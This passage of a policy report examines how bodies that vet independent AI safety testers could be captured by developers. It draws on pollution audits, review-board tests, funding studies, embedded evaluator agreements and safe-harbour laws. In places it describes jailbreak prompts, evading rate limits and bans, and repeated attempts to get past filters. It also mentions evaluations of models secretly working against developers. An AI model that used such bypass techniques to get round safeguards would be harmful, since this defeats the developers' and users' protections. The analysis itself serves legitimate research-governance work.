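| Favouritism among academic insiders | Reviewers know the applicants or the developer's staff | Reviewers' former colleagues and students get approval more easily than strangers with similar plans |
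| Fear for the institution's reputation | The press may blame a university for misuse but will rarely notice a refusal | The office rejects disturbing topics, keeps asking for more legal review or never decides |

All these signs have innocent explanations. A project that embarrasses a developer may also be riskier than most, and a reviewer's former student may have learned to write a better plan. A single refusal proves little, so an observer would need to compare many similar applications.

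### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on dependence comes from a trial in India. The state of Gujarat requires many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the customer. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement at about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. The trial lasted two years and made four changes:

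- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool
- a separate team measured some of the same chimneys again to check the auditors' readings
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. This difference remained when the researchers compared reports by the same auditing firms under both systems, so the incentives seem to have mattered more than the honesty of particular firms. Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters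 made the largest cuts.

This supports having someone other than developers choose and pay vetting bodies, with some reservations. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Those measurements would also be hard to copy in vetting, because nobody can measure whether a rejected tester would have behaved well, whereas a second team can measure a chimney again. The nearest equivalent is to have a second reviewer judge some applications without seeing the first decision.

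Gujarat's auditors pleased their customers by passing factories that should have failed. A vetting body might also err in the opposite direction, pleasing a developer by refusing testers it should approve. Those refusals would be harder to detect, because someone can later measure the pollution from a wrongly passed factory, but a study that was never carried out leaves no results to check.

### A fictitious study and three ethics boards

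In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most medical research on people. Many boards belong to universities, but some are independent companies that charge researchers or their sponsors for reviews. In 2009 GAO, the congressional audit office, tested three of the independent boards. Its investigators invented a medical device company and a gel that surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens after an operation. They sent the three boards a proposal to test the gel on people.

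One of the three boards, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved the study unanimously. It hadn't checked the application, which falsely stated that regulators had cleared the gel for sale. The other two boards rejected the study, and their reviewers called it "awful" and "a piece of junk". GAO also registered a fictitious review board with the Department of Health and Human Services under invented names, and a real research company then asked this board to review a study.

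After GAO presented its findings to Congress, the Food and Drug Administration sent Coast a warning letter. Coast agreed to stop approving new studies under the agency's rules, and in April 2009 it announced that it would close. The company complained that the government had deceived it with forged documents.

Three boards are too few to show how common such failures are, and the test can't distinguish capture from carelessness. Coast had a financial reason to please the people who sent it work, but so did the two boards that refused. But the result shows that a vetting body can follow its procedures, hold a vote and still miss an obvious problem. GAO's fictitious board also shows why developers would need to check more than a prospective partner's paperwork.

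An auditor could use the same method to look for capture in AI testing. It could send a vetting body two applications from equally qualified fictitious researchers, proposing the same methods and number of requests. One would test whether the partner developer's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and the other would test a rival's chatbot for the same problem. If the body repeatedly approved only the tests of the rival's chatbot, the risk of the research would not explain the difference. The auditor would have to limit the number of fake applications to avoid delaying real ones.

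### Does developers' money change what universities find?

Universities that might vet testers already receive a lot from developers. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announces a commitment of more than $250 million through 2027 to outside scientific research. The total includes $50 million for NextGenAI, which supports research institutions, as well as work with the US Department of Energy and free access for 100,000 academics. Part of the commitment therefore consists of OpenAI's own products. The company says its strategy is "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention".

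A university president who hopes for another grant from OpenAI could ask the vetting office to be careful with a study of ChatGPT, or the staff could guess what the president wants, even if OpenAI never mentions the money to them. The researchers most likely to sit on a review panel may also have their own grants to protect. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) looked at computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and found that slightly more than half of those whose funding it could determine had received money from large technology companies. It measured only financial ties, so the figure doesn't show that the money changed anyone's findings.

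Medicine has better evidence on whether funding affects findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry funding. The industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Yet they were no worse by the usual measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment.

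One explanation is that sponsors choose their questions, for instance by comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. Some of the difference might be harmless, if companies mainly pay for trials of drugs that already look promising.

The evidence from nutrition research is less certain. *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (Chartres, Fabbri and Bero, 2016) combined eight earlier comparisons. Industry-funded studies were 31% more likely to reach favourable conclusions, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the result was also compatible with a large effect.

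There seems to be no equivalent comparison of funded and unfunded AI safety tests. If the medical pattern applies, developers' money would affect which projects a university approves more than it would affect the results of any one project, so someone who checked only the quality of published studies would miss its influence.

### What terms did OpenAI give its embedded assessors?

Specialist evaluators' relationships with developers offer more direct evidence. These evaluators examine models rather than vet people, but they depend on the developer for access, as a vetting body would. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

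In August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's automated agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions and could not send prompts to the main model involved. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that the investigators changed the report's emphasis and tone, among other things, after OpenAI commented. The investigators said that, apart from the cuts they marked, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions, and they praised the access OpenAI had given them.

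The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people, that both companies privately sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. A third person said that information a laboratory considers secret may also be what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

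*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises how the companies defended themselves to Reuters. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could tell readers about large cuts. According to the two sources, both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but three days later Anthropic seemed to have moved forward with some evaluators.

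On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. The table describes their assignments, mostly as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Organisation | Assignment | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
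| Goodfire | Study the calculations inside models to monitor training and find faults | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Look for unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and error | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

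The terms give the evaluators real but limited independence. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce has editorial control over its report, but that OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

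According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has a similar right to explain its conditions and limits. OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a worried employee told Apollo about a serious problem that left no other evidence, OpenAI could keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them. Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

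Critics said this fell well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners and deserved credit for a voluntary programme, but hadn't kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo has also reportedly called its terms too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, though the source is a minor outlet, EconoTimes (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*,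 2026).

OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

Evaluators who depend on a developer can still publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. In November, METR published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own development, which NPR credits with raising concern in the field. However, outsiders can't know what METR might have written if it had no relationship to protect.

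A vetting body for ordinary keys would need less from developers than these evaluators do. It wouldn't see trade secrets, so developers would have a weaker excuse for controlling what the body published. Deeper access is also more useful for some studies than others. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could see, how many queries it could send and how much computing capacity it had. More queries and capacity helped more than seeing the model's internals when auditors measured whether a model treated two groups differently, but seeing the internals was decisive for detecting that a developer had swapped one answer for another. These were simulations, two of them with small models built for the purpose, but they suggest that many testers could do without the privileges that make evaluators dependent on developers.

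### Officials, insiders and reputations

A vetting body that avoids developers' money may have to rely on the government's. In April 2025 NSF, the agency behind NAIRR, began cancelling grants on subjects that no longer matched its priorities, including misinformation. A body funded through NAIRR might therefore hesitate to approve a study of whether chatbots spread false claims about an election, even if no official objected. The government also has a say in commercial access, since it works with Anthropic on applications for the company's most sensitive security tier.

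Academics have a long record of favouritism in grant reviews. In *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, Wennerås and Wold (1997) examined 114 applications for research fellowships in Sweden. Applicants with ties to a committee member received higher scores than equally productive applicants without them. That member did not score the applicant, so the advantage came from the other reviewers. This small study of one committee suggests that asking a conflicted reviewer to step aside may not be enough.

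The problem could be worse in AI safety because the field is small. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. That standard may be too strict for a field with few qualified people, and METR disclosed the ties voluntarily. But a body staffed by this community might trust familiar applicants more readily than a hostile journalist or artist, without anyone intending to be unfair.

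Fear for an institution's reputation is harder to separate from the other pressures. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding down its Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse and election rumours, after lawsuits and a congressional investigation. Stanford denied that it was closing the group and said that its founding grants were running out. An outsider can't easily tell whether Stanford acted out of fear or lack of funding. A vetting office that quietly stopped approving controversial projects could give a similar explanation, such as a shortage of reviewers.

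### How well would the safeguards work?

Pooled funding deals with the most obvious form of dependence, which is financial. Developers, foundations and perhaps governments would pay into a common fund, and independent trustees would use it to support the vetting bodies. This need not be expensive, since one per cent of OpenAI's $250 million commitment would pay ten reviewers $125,000 a year for two years. But if one developer supplied most of the fund, the trustees would worry about losing its money. Several developers might also share an interest, such as discouraging studies that could lead to regulation of the whole industry. Even with pooled funding, vetting bodies would depend on developers' cooperation. Eight foundations paid for Social Science One but couldn't make Facebook hand over the data on time.

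Assigning applications by lot would prevent a developer from steering its critics to a friendly vetting body, and the Gujarat trial supports this approach. Each application would go to a body drawn at random from those able to judge it. If two out of ten bodies were captured, about one critic in five would still be assigned to one of them, but random assignment would help expose those two. Over time each body would receive a similar mix of applicants, so one that refused far more critical projects than the others couldn't claim that its applicants were worse.

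The drawback is that the body judging the project would lack local knowledge of the applicant. Her own university could still confirm who she is, as it does for a library card.

Competition between vetting bodies is another way to weaken a developer's influence, because a critic refused by one body can apply to the next. But it also rewards leniency. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and drivers were more likely to switch garages after their car failed. A vetting body whose income or standing grew with the number of researchers it approved would have the same incentive to be lenient, and both careless applicants and attackers would look for the most lenient body.

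If developers choose the vetting body, competition has the opposite effect, because bodies that want more agreements with developers have a reason to be strict with researchers who might embarrass one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for favourable auditors, and standard terms would suit vetting too. Assigning applications to vetting bodies at random would stop both researchers and developers from shopping for a favourable one, provided that the number of applications a body receives doesn't depend on how many it approves.

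A fixed term protects a vetting body from losing its position after one unpopular decision. Meta could replace Michigan with a French organisation as reviewer for its Content Library. A five-year agreement that a developer could end early only for proven misconduct would make such a replacement harder. The protection weakens towards the end of the term, when the body starts to think about renewal. It would be safer if the trustees of the common fund decided on renewal, or if the body had to take a break after each term. Long terms also make it harder to replace a body that is merely bad at its job.

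Publishing refusals would let outsiders look for the patterns in the first table. The body could report the number of applications, approvals and refusals by topic and developer, giving reasons without naming applicants. If it approved 80 of 100 neutral projects and 50 of 100 that might embarrass a developer, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce that gap. If a small university approved eight of ten neutral projects and five of ten potentially embarrassing ones, the percentage gap would be the same, but with 13 approvals among 20 applications, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 35% of the time. Small bodies would have to pool their figures over several years or with other bodies. Even perfect statistics would leave out researchers who never applied because they expected a refusal.

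Appeals can correct individual mistakes if the person who hears them is outside the system. Transluce's agreement shows how hard this is to arrange. A dispute over access or redactions goes first to its contact at OpenAI, and may then go to executives and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls that committee independent, but it belongs to the foundation that controls the company. An appeals panel for testers would need members not appointed by the developer or the vetting body, the power to order an approval, and a deadline short enough for a student to still finish a project. The panel wouldn't catch lenient decisions, because nobody appeals against an approval, so outsiders would also need to review some approvals regularly.

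Conflict-of-interest rules are the most common safeguard and probably the easiest to evade. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a separate organisation to supervise the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which might gain work from more auditing, though stricter conflict rules would also restrict them.

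The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. A common format makes it easier to compare agreements and spot unusually restrictive ones. But disclosing a restriction doesn't remove it, so even if Transluce tells readers that it couldn't publish anything about internal models, they will still know nothing about those models.

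Rules about equity and payments can also miss less direct incentives. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable by itself, which is some evidence of its independence. Still, an assessor that owns no shares in a developer and takes no money from it can hope to be bought by it one day. A young researcher on a vetting panel may hope for a job at the company whose critics she is judging. A waiting period of a year or two before she could take that job would reduce the temptation, though it might make good reviewers harder to recruit.

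A rule against financial dependence that covered whole universities would exclude many of those most capable of vetting, since developers give so many of them money, credits or free accounts. A narrower rule could forbid developers from funding the vetting office itself, except through the common fund, and require the university to publicly disclose everything else it receives from them. It could also bar reviewers with a grant from a developer from judging projects about that developer's models. Given what happened in Sweden, those applications should probably go to a different university's panel rather than to a colleague at the same university.

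## Could good-faith testers be protected without vetting them first?

Developers or lawmakers could publish rules of conduct and protect anyone who followed them. Nobody would approve testers in advance, so there would be no vetting body to capture, and no reviewer could favour former colleagues or turn away a developer's critics.

Alex Abdo and four co-authors worked out this idea for social media in *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, a 2022 white paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They drafted a US law that would stop platforms from suing, and prosecutors from charging, anyone whose research or journalism met certain conditions. The main ones are that the project must:

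- aim to inform the public about a matter of public concern, and use the information for nothing else
- collect only public information, details of advertisements, or other data that the Federal Trade Commission has cleared
- take reasonable steps to protect users' privacy
- avoid placing a material burden on the platform's systems

The law would protect people based on their project rather than their profession. Abdo and colleagues point out that people without credentials do a lot of useful research, and that "researcher" and "journalist" are hard to define. They also didn't want platforms or the government to have the power to define those terms. Under a similar law for AI, Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney suspended, would have had the same protection as a professor.

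Testers would judge for themselves whether their projects complied. If a company sued, they would have to prove compliance in court. This is a weakness because, as the white paper itself observes, few researchers can afford a legal fight with a large company. A cautious student might still want someone to approve her project first.

### Filters can't wait for a verdict

In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to write a similar exception into its terms. Facebook considered this for months and then refused, saying it couldn't distinguish good-faith from bad-faith uses of the same tools. Abdo and colleagues reply that the law already makes such distinctions, and cite US rules on medical records and the EU's Digital Services Act. But both examples involve checks in advance. The EU vets researchers who want private data, and American researchers who want medical records without patients'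 consent normally need a review board's approval.

Facebook's objection is stronger for AI. Much of what makes a test good-faith research happens after the model answers, when the tester deletes the output, reports the flaw and waits to publish. A court can review this conduct a year later, but an automated filter has to decide within seconds, using only the prompt and the account's history.

Suspending an account also can't take back working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The threat of a lawsuit or prosecution deters only people the authorities can identify and reach, so an anonymous attacker in another country may have little to fear.

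But these arguments are mainly about individual requests. A developer has to block a dangerous request immediately, while it can usually take a day or two to decide whether to close an account. It could keep its filters on for everyone and, except in an emergency, have a person review an account before suspending it. The filters wouldn't hurt the doctoral student with the scam messages, because she is counting refusals. A scammer would keep his account a little longer, though the developer could limit his requests in the meantime.

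The Knight Institute's draft law would let platforms keep their technical barriers and add new ones. In 2020 Facebook told researchers at New York University to stop using a browser add-on that collected the ads volunteers saw. When they refused, Facebook suspended their accounts, which also cut them off from two of its research tools. The draft law would have given them a defence if Facebook had sued, but apparently no right to get their accounts back. A conduct-based law for AI testing would need a separate rule on suspensions.

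### Register first, review later

Longpre and colleagues sketch a compromise in an appendix, for developers that won't let partner organisations approve testers. Researchers would register their plans with the developer, which would consult them only if it flagged an account. It would work like this:

1. The researcher registers her plan, along with her API key and proof of affiliation.
2. She reports the flaws she finds through the same platform, so the developer can match them to the form.
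3. If the developer flags her account and finds no form, it can suspend the account.
4. If there is a form, the developer checks her institution, her topics and dates, and whether she has followed the disclosure rules. It can still suspend her if she passes all three checks.
5. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in about 30 days. The developer can also ask the head of her department whether the institution stands by her work.

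This could save a lot of review time. Suppose 10,000 researchers register and the developer flags 5% of them. Reviewing all 10,000 in advance, at half an hour each, would take 5,000 hours. Reviewing only the 500 flagged accounts, at four hours each, would take 2,000. But the saving disappears if the developer flags more than one researcher in eight, which could easily happen when so many of them are trying to break the rules.

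Reviewers would also see the tester's actual prompts, which are better evidence than a plan. An attacker can describe a sensible study of fraud, but he would struggle to explain why his prompts imitate a real bank and include customers' names.

The drawback is that an honest researcher could lose her account in the middle of a project. Under pre-review, she would know before she started whether she had permission. The developer could reduce the damage by leaving her account open with a lower limit during the appeal, unless her requests were dangerous.

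The appeal is especially important because the developer makes the first decision and can suspend someone who passes every check. Under the 2024 proposal's model commitments, the developer promises not to limit research on the grounds that it "may be against the interests of our company". Without an independent reviewer, the developer would also decide whether it had kept that promise.

This process still judges people by more than their conduct, because the first check depends on a list of acceptable institutions. That list is much like the list of partners that NAIRR would help draw up for pre-review. Approving institutions is less work than approving individuals, but Southen would fail the check no matter how carefully he behaved.

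Without the list, anyone could register by filling in a form. A scammer could register a study of scams and point to it when the developer flagged him. Developers could instead accept unaffiliated testers who had verified their identity, and start them with a low request limit. This would still be vetting, but it would be much lighter and wouldn't require testers to have an employer.

### How much protection does the law give?

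Testers worry most about two US laws. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers.

The US Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201 every three years. In October 2024 it refused one for research on the trustworthiness of AI. Suzy Wilson, an official there, said that the request "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and that the decision was not a judgement on the research (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, said that the problems came from companies' control of their own platforms and that legislators or another agency might be better placed to address them (Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA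 Anti-Hacking Carveout*).

The refusal helped researchers in one respect. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the office found that three common techniques do not in themselves violate Section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. The center is not neutral, since its Hacking Policy Council had asked for this clarification. It acknowledges that researchers who break encryption for purposes other than security may still violate the section, and that other laws still apply.

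The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is less clear. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to see. But the Court did not decide whether contract terms can make part of a computer off limits. Abdo and colleagues say it is also unclear what happens when a company explicitly revokes someone's access. A tester who opens a second account after a ban may therefore be safe under one law and at risk under the other. Even if both laws protect the tester, the developer can still close the second account.

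The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers gives some reassurance. But it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", Ilona Cohen of the bug bounty company HackerOne says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For instance, a study of an AI model's biased or false answers may not count as security research.

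### HackerOne's voluntary promise

HackerOne (2026) tried to fill this gap in January with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action over it, and make limited exceptions to their terms of service. They also promise to support researchers if someone else sues over authorised work. These commitments cover only AI systems the organisation owns or controls.

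HackerOne's standard terms improve on those that Meta and Anthropic had in 2024. Under them, an organisation should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, or withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practices, though HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute.

It is unclear who has adopted the terms. HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research is on by default for new programmes, but customers have to opt in to the AI version, which then appears as a badge on their page. Neither the announcement nor HackerOne's guide names an adopter. The announcement lists Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has opted in. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes, and neither company answered its request for comment.

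Adopting a safe harbour might also change less than it seems to. HackerOne says its safe harbours do not alter a programme's scope, so a developer could adopt the AI version and leave its most popular chatbot out of scope. The AI version also doesn't mention account suspensions. Its exceptions to the terms of service might cover them, but a researcher would want that in writing.

### Would Congress protect testers?

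Voluntary promises may not spread far. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), who also worked on the delegation proposal, report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that several companies had indicated they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, they asked Congress to extend the Defense Department's bug bounty for AI models to unsafe behaviour, and to add generative AI to the research safe harbour in the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act.

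The 2022 version of that U.S. bill has one section on "qualified researchers" and another on a safe harbour for research on social media. In the earlier draft that Abdo and colleagues describe, the National Science Foundation would approve projects that needed platforms' private data. The safe harbour would protect people who collected public information, and they would not need prior approval. AI testing could be divided in the same way, with vetting for testers who want deeper access and rules of conduct for those who use ordinary accounts.

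Protection from suspension would give an attacker who posed as a tester more time to find a flaw. Klyman and colleagues argue that more safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway, but some attackers are less capable than a foreign government and might need that extra time. They argue more convincingly that a safe harbour protects only people who follow strict rules, so an impostor who broke them could still face legal action.

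The most relevant bill since then is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors, and the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. The bill deals with outside evaluation but has no safe harbour for independent researchers.

The bill specifies who may carry out official evaluations. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had sound methods. Once hired, it would see the developer's unredacted records and report at least every six months on how well the developer controlled catastrophic risks, such as a single incident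 that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

The licensed organisation would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. A university that vetted testers would probably want similar protection, but the bill doesn't give it any.

The bill wouldn't ban unlicensed testing, so developers' usage policies would continue to govern it. Members of the public could confidentially report serious incidents to the Commerce Department, but the bill wouldn't stop a developer from suspending the person who found the problem.

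The bill could also make it harder for states to protect testers. It would bar them from placing new duties on developers in several areas, including outside evaluation of catastrophic risks. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this clause targets laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A state probably couldn't require developers to let independent researchers test whether a model helps with biological weapons. It might still be able to protect the doctoral student, because scam messages would rarely count as a catastrophic risk.

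### Models that need no account

Researchers who download a model's weights don't need to be vetted or worry about suspensions, and no company sees their prompts. They can also examine the model's internal calculations and repeat a test years later on the same version.

Researchers who download a model may still have to follow its licence. Longpre and colleagues note that Llama 2's licence ended a user's right to use the model if its outputs became part of intellectual property litigation. Meta couldn't delete a downloaded copy, but a university's lawyers would probably tell its researchers to stop using it.

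For some questions, downloaded models are a good substitute. The doctoral student could run several of them to test whether models in general refuse scam requests less often in languages with little written material online. If all the ones she tried did, she would have reason to suspect the same weakness in ChatGPT or Claude, but she would need an account to confirm it.

A commercial product also contains more than a model. A refusal may come from the model itself, from a separate filter that read the prompt, or from the website, which can cut off an answer. Longpre and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to tell these apart. Researchers can't learn from a downloaded model how a company's filters behave, whether its monitoring catches an attacker, or what changed in last week's update. They need this information to judge the risk to the product's users.

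Open models weaken the case for vetting testers. If anyone can download a model that writes convincing scam messages, vetting everyone who wants to test a closed model for that ability prevents little harm. This argument doesn't apply to dangerous abilities that only closed models have.

### Which tests need vetting?

A promise not to suspend an attacker's account helps him mainly by giving him more attempts. Suppose each attempt to get past a filter has a one in 1,000 chance of success, independently of the others. If the developer suspends him after 50 attempts, he has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. With 2,000 attempts, his chance is about 86%. The extra harm is small if he gets a scam message, but even one success could be disastrous if he gets help with a biological weapon.

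This suggests different rules for different tests.

| Kind of test | What could go wrong if the tester is an attacker | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers of permitted questions, such as tests for flattery or bad medical advice | Little beyond the load on the developer's computers | No vetting; a published limit on requests |
| Forbidden but less dangerous content, with filters on, such as scam messages | He keeps an ordinary account for longer | Registration, with review and an appeal if the developer flags the account |
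| Repeated attempts to get help with cyberattacks or dangerous pathogens, with filters on | He has more chances to obtain something that nobody can take back | Vetting of the person and the plan before any promise not to suspend |
| Models without safeguards, or access to weights | He gets dangerous help without having to defeat a filter | Vetting by an independent panel, with secure systems and close monitoring |

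The first two rows probably include most of the studies that Longpre and colleagues want to protect. A developer could protect them without a partner university if it accepted independent appeals and let people without an institution register.

The case for vetting is strongest in the last row, where the developer removes a safeguard for a particular person. The third row is harder to judge because vetting wouldn't prevent the first attempts from an ordinary account but would limit who could continue.

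Someone would also have to decide which topics belong in the third row. Developers have an incentive to make the list long, because testers would again need permission for every topic on it. The list could be short and public, name specific dangers such as pathogens and attacks on power grids, and require an outside body's approval. That would make it harder for developers to label a test dangerous because it was embarrassing.
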